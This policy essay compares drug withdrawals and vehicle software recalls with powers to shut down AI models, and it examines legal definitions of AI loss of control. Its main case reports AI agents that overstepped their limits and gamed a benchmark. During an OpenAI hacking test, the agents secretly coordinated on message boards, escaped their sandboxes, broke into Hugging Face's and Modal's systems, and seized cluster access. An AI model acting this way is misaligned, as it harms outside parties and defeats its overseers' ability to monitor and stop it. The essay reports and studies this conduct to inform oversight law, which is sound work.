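Under Article 116 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, national authorities must suspend, revoke or change a medicine's authorisation if they consider the medicine harmful or ineffective, or if its benefits no longer outweigh its risks. Article 117 requires them to stop supply and withdraw the medicine from the market on similar grounds.

The urgent procedure begins in Article 107i. A member state that considers urgent action necessary can suspend a medicine and prohibit its use on its territory before any EU-wide decision. It must give its reasons to the European Commission, the European Medicines Agency and the other member states by the next working day. The agency's safety committee then has 60 days from the submission of information to make a recommendation, and further steps lead to a decision for the whole EU. The medicine can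 therefore be off that country's market while the scientific assessment takes place.

### Restrictions short of removal

A regulator can also keep a medicine available under tighter conditions. The mildest step is to strengthen the warnings on its label. In the United States, the most serious is a boxed warning, printed in a black frame at the top of the prescribing information. Warnings depend on doctors and patients changing their habits. Phenformin's makers had revised its label in January 1977 and argued that this would reduce the number of cases, but the Secretary concluded that new labels would not reduce use quickly enough.

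When a drug's label is not enough to ensure safe use, FDA can require a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The programme may limit who can prescribe the drug or require that patients receive it in certain settings, as a federal appeals court explained in an opinion reprinted in the *Danco Stay Appendix* (2026).

These conditions can change as evidence accumulates. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), FDA cut the number of required visits for mifepristone from three to one and allowed qualified nurse practitioners to prescribe it. The agency also dropped a special requirement for prescribers to report serious complications other than deaths, which reduces their work but leaves less evidence for the next review. Louisiana has since challenged the looser rules in court.

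Withdrawing a drug abruptly can injure people who already depend on it. Someone with epilepsy who suddenly stops taking medication, for example, may have dangerous seizures. EU law therefore allows authorities, in exceptional circumstances, to keep a withdrawn medicine available to existing patients for a transitional period. Makena's manufacturer asked for a similar period so that women could finish their courses, but the FDA refused because there was no good evidence that finishing would help them.

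For AI, an authority could bar a model from running unsupervised agents but let it continue answering questions, or keep it available only to named hospitals. Either restriction would give users time to move to a fallback, but it would be useful only if the developer could still enforce it.

### AI models without a licence

Regulators can stop the sale of a medicine by withdrawing its approval. Most AI models go on sale without prior approval, so an authority that wants one shut down needs a separate power to prohibit its use. AI software that qualifies as a medical device is an exception, because the FDA's device powers already apply to it. For other AI, lawmakers could require a licence for the most capable models, but licensing would not deal with copies people have already downloaded.

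Under the U.S. Code, new safety information about a drug can come from clinical trials, reports of side effects, studies after approval and published research. With enough patients, regulators can estimate how many deaths a drug causes per thousand users a year and compare that with the deaths it prevents. Near misses with AI could provide similar evidence, but the first serious loss of control might happen with no earlier cases to count.

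The greatest difference between withdrawing a medicine and withdrawing an AI system is the time available. The Secretary took 94 days to issue an order against phenformin under an "immediate" power, and general marketing took a further 90 days to end. An AI agent could do its damage in minutes. The power over medical devices would suit AI better, because distribution stops first and the company gets its hearing within 10 days. Officials would still have little time to weigh benefits against risks once an emergency began, so they would have to do most of that weighing beforehand, deciding which uses of a model to stop at once and which, such as those in hospitals, to keep running until a replacement is ready.

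## How vehicle safety recalls work when the fault is in software

Unlike a kettle or a pill, many cars can change after they leave the factory, because the manufacturer can send them new software over the internet. The United States applies the same recall law to that software as to brakes and wheels. Vehicle recalls therefore show how regulators handle a product whose faults lie in its behaviour and whose maker can change that behaviour remotely. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, runs the system under a 1966 statute.

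### What counts as a safety defect

In the early 1960s, General Motors (GM) sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with campers. The government argued that a large number of broken wheels was a defect whatever the cause. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both positions in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975). It held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, which includes any misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Failures from ordinary age and wear do not count.

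A "significant" number of failures means more than a trivial number, even if it is a small share of the parts produced. Courts consider how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how much safe driving depends on the part. A few dozen broken wheels might therefore be significant even if the same number of broken radios would not be. The defect must also create an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

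If a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government does not have to show why it failed. The manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that owners abused the vehicle in unforeseeable ways. In one case over truck wheels, the government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 wheel failures, but some of their trucks had carried far more than the rated weight. The appeals court therefore overturned the government's early win and left it for trial to decide whether the overloading was foreseeable.

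Software faults rarely leave a broken part, which can make a defect harder to prove. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government relied on circumstantial evidence that a model's brakes locked too early, and GM won. The court contrasted this evidence with that in the earlier wheels case, where the broken wheels were themselves signs of a defect. A modern car's logs can supply some of the missing evidence, but the manufacturer usually holds them.

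### From suspicion to a free repair

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA and the owners. A federal regulation requires the manufacturer to report to the agency within five working days of that decision. This reporting period starts later than the one for consumer products, which starts once a company has information pointing to a possible hazard. A federal court ruled in 1983 that the duty also applies to a carmaker that should have recognised the defect, so a company cannot safely avoid a recall by never deciding whether a defect affects safety.

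NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative or at an outsider's request. In September 2026, someone sent the agency a petition with three video links, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones. NHTSA opened a review of the petition on 9 October, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

An investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation and may move on to a more detailed engineering analysis, and neither is quick. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) shows that the agency spent 17 months on its preliminary evaluation of how Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, copes with poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded a Full Self-Driving investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA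 Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The agency closed a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking, which covered 695,000 Teslas, after more than four years, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

If NHTSA concludes that a vehicle is defective and the manufacturer disagrees, the agency makes an initial decision and shares its evidence with the manufacturer. The manufacturer and any other interested person can respond. NHTSA can then make a final decision and order the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the defect. A manufacturer that still refuses can force the government to prove its case from the beginning in court, as GM did over the wheels.

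Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer of a recalled vehicle chooses whether to repair it, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. If it chooses repair and fails to fix the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or give a refund. The remedy is free unless the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the recall.

Private owners can normally keep driving a recalled car. Dealers, however, may not deliver a new one until it is fixed, and rental companies must stop renting out affected cars within 24 hours of receiving the notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles. For the most dangerous defects, NHTSA or the manufacturer issues a "do not drive" warning. In November 2022, for example, owners of about 276,000 older Dodge and Chrysler cars received one because their Takata airbags could explode and spray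 metal fragments. But the warning is only advice, and NHTSA cannot immobilise the cars of people who ignore it.

Manufacturers report on each recall for eight quarters, and NHTSA publishes the share of vehicles they have fixed. That share is much higher when repairs are free. The D.C. Circuit cited a 1973 Senate report in which 75% of owners responded to recalls with free repairs, compared with 7.6% in one case where GM refused to pay.

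### Recalls over the air

In an over-the-air recall, the manufacturer reports the defect and notifies owners as usual, but the car downloads the repair, so nobody has to book a garage visit. In early 2025, Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars that could lose power steering assistance and sent them new software. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

Remote updates also let a company change how its cars behave without telling the regulator that anything was wrong. Recall law still applies when a safety defect is repaired with software, but an outsider may struggle to tell a repair from an improvement. This problem arose after what was then the largest recall of a driver-assistance system.

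### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot combines automatic steering with a cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency started presenting its concerns to Tesla in meetings in October 2023, and on 12 December the company filed a recall of about two million cars. Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Under the wheels ruling, a manufacturer is responsible for misuse it can foresee, and it can easily foresee that drivers may pay less attention when the car steers itself.

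The update made five changes:

- Drivers could choose to turn on Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering switched off the cruise control as well, so the car slowed and the driver was more likely to notice.
- Autopilot became stricter about attention as the car approached traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched it on.
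- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen.

NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 after finding that Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient in some circumstances. At the same time, it opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA had counted 20 crashes in cars with the update. When its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off while the car was moving. Tesla had also changed part of the remedy after releasing it, and had issued separate updates outside the recall to reduce skids on wet roads and crashes in turning lanes.

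Two million cars will have some crashes whatever their software does, so twenty crashes do not prove that the repair failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven on Autopilot each week, with and without the update, which would let it compare crash rates. It also asked why Tesla had left the other updates out of the recall.

By January 2026, Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that depend on garage visits come close to that rate. But a car counts as repaired once the update is installed, even if its owner never turned on the one-pull setting. As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA had apparently not published a conclusion on whether the update worked.

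### Cruise and the suspension of its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of GM, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her under the car for about 20 feet.

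Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later said the video Cruise showed had ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers the company hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video at meetings with regulators but had trouble with their internet connection, and that they had not mentioned the dragging.

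On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without drivers, with immediate effect. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver on board. Two days later the company voluntarily paused driverless operations across the country.

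In early November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. The new version kept a car still after a crash like the one in San Francisco. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. NHTSA might have struggled to show a "significant number of failures" from a single crash, but a company can decide for itself that one crash justifies a recall.

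| | California's permit suspension | Federal recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unreasonable risk to the public, or misleading the regulator | A safety defect in the software |
| Decision-maker | The state DMV | Cruise, with NHTSA able to order a recall if it refused |
| Effect | Driverless cars had to stop at once, but only in California | Every car needed new software |
| End | Cruise had to satisfy the DMV | Cruise installed the update |

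The DMV could act before anyone had designed a repair because Cruise needed the state's permission to run its cars. The suspension still came 22 days after the crash, and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. A regulator that can suspend a permit immediately may lose much of that advantage if it relies on the company's account. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for omitting from its crash reports that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise also admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

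The crash also shows that stopping can cause harm. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after some collisions so that it would not block traffic, and the car dragged the pedestrian as it did so. Shutting down an AI agent could also cause harm if the agent were halfway through transferring a hospital's patient records.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, owns and operates its robotaxis. It filed four software recalls between May 2025 and June 2026.

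| Date reported | Vehicles | Software covered | What the car might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Versions before the release of 7 November 2024 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Versions from 20 August until the release of 5 November 2025 | Pass a stopped school bus |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems before changes made on 20 April 2026 | Slow down, then drive into standing water |
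| June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation system | Enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) shows that the company reported the barrier fault six months after it released software to replace the affected versions. Its report on school buses (Waymo, 2025) also covers software it had already replaced. Recalls like these do little to get dangerous software off the road, but they create a public record of the fault that outsiders can use to test the company's claim to have fixed it. The school district in Austin, Texas, said Waymo cars kept passing its buses illegally after the software update.

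Waymo issued the flooding recall before it had a full repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded 40 mph road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed how it operated its cars the same day. It reported the defect on 1 May, as NHTSA (2026) confirmed. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) lists updated maps and tighter limits on driving in bad weather as interim measures, with a permanent fix still in development. Waymo reported the construction-zone fault on 12 June and began updating the software four days later, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

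### Stopping a vehicle type in the EU and the UK

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, whereas in the EU a manufacturer must get approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a national authority that finds a serious risk must require the manufacturer to correct it. If the manufacturer does too little, or the danger is urgent, the authority can provisionally prohibit sales and registrations or require a recall. A United Nations rule that the EU applies requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects anything the authority approved, and to have the approval extended if it does. An authority can therefore examine some updates before cars receive them, while NHTSA had to ask Tesla about its changes afterwards.

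Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State can authorise vehicles that drive themselves safely and legally, and can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A suspension applies to self-driving, so a person could presumably still drive a car with ordinary controls. The government plans to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027.

### How far the comparison holds for a hosted AI model

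A robotaxi fleet is the closest existing match for a hosted AI model. Waymo controls every car, has records of what each one did, and can change or stop the whole fleet without any action by passengers. The developer of a hosted model has the same kind of control over its servers. Tesla's customers own their cars, but its software fix still reached nearly all of them.

The legal test for a defect also suits AI because, as in consumer law, nobody has to explain a failure to prove a defect. Developers often cannot tell which of a model's billions of weights produced an action. Under a rule like the one in the wheels case, a regulator could show that agents repeatedly ignored commands to stop, and the developer would then have to show that customers had misused them in unforeseeable ways. But because the test counts failures, it could be met too late to prevent a first serious loss of control.

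The comparison is weaker when it comes to identifying what a recall covers. A vehicle recall report has to identify a fixed population, such as 3,067 robotaxis running software from a particular period. An AI developer could name a model version instead, but the same version behaves differently depending on its instructions and the tools a customer has connected to it. The D.C. Circuit recognized a simple form of this problem when it noted that the same part might be defective in police cars but not in family cars. A popular AI model may have thousands of uses, many of them unknown to its developer. The recall would also miss any uncounted copies of the model's weights.

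Vehicle law also assumes that the manufacturer can define a remedy. Waymo could specify that its cars must detect and stay out of construction zones, then test whether they did. A developer whose model ignores shutdown commands may not know what to change, and further training might remove the behaviour only in situations like the training examples. Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. Even with cars, NHTSA has found it hard to establish whether larger warnings and stricter monitoring made Autopilot safer.

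California's suspension of Cruise is a better guide than the later recall to handling an AI model with no known repair. The DMV first suspended the company's permits, and Cruise then had to show when its cars could safely return. But most AI developers have no permit that a regulator could suspend.

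## Defining loss of control so that a law can apply it

Before a regulator can order a shutdown for loss of control, the law has to define it. Existing definitions rely on four kinds of fact: the goal a model pursues, what it does, whether it responds to human commands, and how much harm results. Harm and actions are much easier to observe than goals. Anyone can count injured people, and a developer's logs show what its agents did, but nobody can read a model's goal directly from its weights. An incident in July 2026 is a good test of these definitions because AI agents went far outside their permitted limits without injuring anyone.

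### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of their hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test, called ExploitGym, required agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not supposed to reach the internet. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full ability.

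The trouble began two months earlier, while OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared internal system. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who led the security response in July did not know that agents had turned the shared system into a message board. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the system. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and resumed testing.

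By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet. Some then searched other companies' systems for solutions to the test. On 9 July, one took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. On 11 July, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running an internal research model carried out most of the attack, but others running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

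METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity and began stopping the test runs. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and removed researchers' access to it.

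The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer but kept going because a published paper on ExploitGym indicated that the test also checked how they had found the answer, although OpenAI's version did not.

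Agents in the same test behaved differently. Some read the message board and declined to take part, and one called the activity there "clearly unethical". Another stopped before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A regulator who saw only a few well-behaved agents would therefore have learned little about the rest.

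OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI's post gives this ratio without the underlying rates, so the drop could be from 50% to below 0.5% or from 1% to below 0.01%. The result suggests that a legal finding of loss of control should name the model and its whole configuration, including safeguards.

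### Research definitions

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses almost the same words. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. The July incident shows that agents were closer to having those capabilities than this judgement implied, though it does not strictly contradict the judgement, because OpenAI regained control by stopping the test runs.

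This definition suits research on catastrophes but would make a poor trigger for a shutdown order. A regulator would have to find that nobody had a clear way to regain control before ordering a company to regain it, and if the company could comply, the definition might not be met.

A fuller wording of the same definition covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases a classification on that difference. If regaining control is impossible, an emergency plan is useless and society can only prepare in advance to prevent that situation. If it is extremely costly, authorities need a plan to contain the system. The paper then separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental ones, such as many agents interacting too quickly for people to supervise.

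Other researchers divide loss of control by degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, to estimate their economic cost. The team placed these on a graph of severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). It then proposed three degrees:

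- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

The July incident would probably count as a deviation. But a regulator cannot apply a cost threshold during an incident, when nobody yet knows the total cost. The graph also uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so it cannot identify an agent that has done little damage so far but that nobody can stop, which is the most important case for a take-down duty to cover.

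The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It defines loss of control as a system straying so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. It lists seven warning signs, including deception, actions to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and rates situations from level 0 (no signs) to level 5 (control has fundamentally failed). Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases that cause measurable harm or combine at least three signs. The July incident could fit level 1 or level 4, because it began in a test but damaged another company's security.

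According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), most of the literature on the subject never defines control. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. By this standard, OpenAI's control failed mainly at sensing, because the company could stop the agents but for weeks did not understand what they were doing.

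Chin and colleagues also argue that control depends on who holds it and at what level. If a bank's agent ignores the bank's commands but the developer can still cut off the model behind it, only the bank has lost control. A statute that refers only to "loss of control" leaves open whether this case counts, so it should specify whose control matters.

### Definitions in laws and bills

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. It describes loss of control as a risk from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, even if no harm results. The July incident fits this definition because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents, even though it could shut them down. However, the definition also covers many trivial events.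 Stix and colleagues point out that it arguably includes a model that cheats to get a higher score on a test.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has the same condition. Both laws require harm for this kind of incident, but neither defines loss of control.

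The July incident caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it would fail that test in both states. Two other clauses come closer to covering it. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk. A model evading its developer's control can count as such a risk, but only if it risks death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The other clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the agents' hidden messages counted as deception.

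The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create federal oversight of the most capable models, copies much of this structure. But its list of critical safety incidents includes "Loss of control of such model" without defining the phrase or requiring injury. The July incident would probably qualify. If a regulator read the phrase broadly, a coding assistant that edits the wrong file might qualify too. A company that did not want to report could read it as covering only an escaped model that nobody can stop.

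The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is more specific. This bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". Such an incident can be:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
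- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Most of its examples describe conduct, such as disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a shutdown mechanism, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

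If the definition centres on the goal, the two sides could end up arguing about a model's purposes even when it is clear from the logs that the model entered another company's servers. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve ExploitGym tasks, and most of them were still trying to do that when they attacked Hugging Face. A lawyer for the company could argue that the goal was the intended one and only the means were unauthorised. The government could reply that breaking into Hugging Face had become a separate goal, and that some agents had stopped working on their assigned tasks to help the group.

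An earlier Senate bill, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, is even broader. It would count as loss of control any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", as Stix and colleagues quote it, whether or not the setting is high-stakes. A translation tool that used American spelling after a request for British spelling would technically meet that definition.

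| Text | What it depends on | Who could observe it | Does the July incident fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Failed human control, with no clear way back | The developer and authorities, after attempts to stop the system | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Failed human command | Mainly the developer | Yes |
| California and New York laws | Death or injury | Outsiders can see the harm; logs may be needed to show the cause | Not as loss of control |
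| FRONTIER Act | Not defined | Unclear | Probably |
| AI Kill Switch Act, loss-of-control scenario | An unintended goal, with examples of conduct | The conduct appears in logs; the goal has to be inferred | Perhaps, unless testing is exempt |

### Whether testing should be exempt

The AI Kill Switch Act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible because a developer that tricks a model into resisting shutdown in a laboratory has found a fault before it could hurt anyone, and the law should not discourage such tests.

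The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters could not have had the incident in mind, though people often discuss the two together. If the bill had been law at the time, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the incident was exempt, because the agents escaped during a structured test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as "routine testing".

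The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets certain conditions, one of which is "a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the exclusion also mentions "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. This presumably includes tests that do not meet those conditions, so a court could read the text either way.

Part of the incident would fall outside the exclusion on any ordinary reading, because agents first exchanged messages and reached the internet during training, which is different from testing. It is also unclear whether the bill covers the research model. The bill applies to companies that make covered technology available to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI's public products might bring the whole company within the bill, including models it uses only internally, but a narrower reading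 would cover only the technology that outsiders can use.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have a better exclusion. Their clause on deception exempts only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A test designed to provoke deception would be exempt, but a hacking test in which a model unexpectedly deceived its developer would not. Congress could also limit the exclusion to tests whose effects all stay inside the controlled environment, so that it ends when an agent leaves.

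### Jailbreaks and ordinary malfunctions

In a jailbreak, a person words a request so that a model does something its developer has tried to prevent. The model may be following that person's instructions reliably. The developer can close the account, block the request or withdraw the model, as happened in June 2026 after a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. This is misuse by a person, and a law can address it through a duty to guard against misuse without defining it as a loss of control.

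The AI Kill Switch Act does not clearly separate loss of control from misuse by a user. A user who gets a chatbot to ignore its safety restrictions has given it a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The bill mentions users separately from operators, so the user's intention does not seem to count. Read literally, the bill could therefore cover a successful jailbreak as a loss-of-control scenario. Congress could avoid this by excluding cases in which a person directed the system's conduct and the company could still stop it. The exclusion would no longer apply if an agent kept working after the company had closed the user's account.

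An ordinary malfunction involves no such person. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after being told not to change anything. They say the event fits the EU Code's definition of loss of control but not the International AI Safety Report's, because there was an obvious way to regain control. Bengio and colleagues classify errors such as flawed code and made-up information as reliability problems, separate from loss of control.

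The cause of a malfunction is a poor basis for a legal definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues argue that an ordinary fault could lead to loss of control even if researchers learned how to give models the right aims. An agent that keeps sending payments because a server has frozen is as dangerous in the short term as one that ignores the stop command to finish its task. The cause becomes important later, when engineers have to repair the agent.

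### A definition based on observable facts

A usable definition would let a regulator act without proving a model's intent. No legislature has adopted the definition proposed here, but each part of it can be checked using logs, outside witnesses or a timed test. It follows the ordinary idea that those responsible for an AI system should be able to direct, limit and stop it, and adds that they should know where it is running.

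| Observable fact | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The system takes an action it has no permission to take | Logs, compared with a written list of permissions | Remove the permission involved, keep the logs and investigate |
| The system is active outside its permitted environment | Network records, or a report from whoever it has reached | Pause the agents involved, cut their connections and warn the owners of affected systems |
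| A stop command fails, or something obstructs it, within a set time | The time of the command and a record of later activity | Stop the computers from outside the system and suspend that version wherever it runs |
| The company cannot account for every running copy | A gap between the company's list and the records of cloud hosts | Suspend all known copies, alert hosts and authorities, and search for the rest |

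A single unauthorised action should not count as loss of control. The wiped database would call for tighter permissions and a report, but probably not a national shutdown. A pattern of unauthorised actions is more serious, and AI law could treat it as a defect, as vehicle law does with a pattern of broken wheels.

Any one of the other three facts would establish loss of control. The company would have to set the time limit for the stop command before putting the system into use. An agent that can transfer money might have 10 seconds to stop, while one that summarises documents overnight might have five minutes. The limit should leave time to reach a safe state if an abrupt stop could hurt someone. Missing the limit should count as loss of control whether the system resisted the command or the stop button was broken.

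Accounting for copies has to cover more than model weights. One of OpenAI's agents left itself a foothold in the application on Modal for launching later attacks. Stopping the model would not necessarily have removed a program or stolen password that an agent had left elsewhere. The company should have to list anything the agents might have left running and anything they could use to get back in.

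If this definition had applied, OpenAI would have had to pause the agents involved on 26 May, when one first reached the internet without permission, 46 days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But a legal trigger is useful only if the right people hear that it has been met, and the team that saw the warning signs did not get the message to those leading the July response.

The definition would also let outsiders establish some of the facts. Hugging Face could see agents on its servers without access to OpenAI's model, records or test instructions. A regulator that received a report from Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI whether any of its agents were responsible, instead of waiting for OpenAI to notice them.

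After an initial stop, the response should depend on why control failed. For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that people can quickly reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. In adversarial cases, he argues, operators must remove the threat before they relax the restrictions, because a contained system may have left dormant copies of itself elsewhere. For the worst cases, his plan includes shutting down power networks. That is far more than is needed for a hosted model that its developer can still stop by turning off the servers.

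### False alarms

Applying even a clear definition requires evidence that its conditions have been met, and monitoring systems make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of control on any given day. A monitor raises an alarm 95% of the time when the system is out of control and 1% of the time when it is not.

Over 100,000 days, the system would be out of control on 100, and the monitor would catch 95 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 days. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms would be genuine, so the chance that any one alarm is genuine is about 8.7%:

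0.001 × 0.95 ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

Suppose a second monitor, equally accurate and independent of the first, checks the system after each alarm. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 genuine alarms but only about 10 of the 999 false ones. If both monitors raise an alarm, the chance that the system is out of control is about 90%. If the second does not, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

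Whether an 8.7% probability of lost control justifies a shutdown depends on what the shutdown would cost. On a simple comparison, a shutdown is worthwhile if the probability is higher than the cost of the outage divided by the harm averted. Suppose a shutdown would avert $1 billion in harm. If a one-hour pause costs $5 million, the threshold is 0.5%, so a single alarm justifies the pause. If a two-week suspension costs $200 million, the threshold is 20%, so the company should wait for a second alarm before suspending the system. It can look for that evidence during the pause.

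The calculation depends on the harm from an unprecedented event, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. If the figure were $10 billion, the threshold for the two-week suspension would fall to 2%, well below the 8.7% from one alarm. Waiting for the second alarm also means that a shutdown cannot avert any harm that occurs in the meantime.

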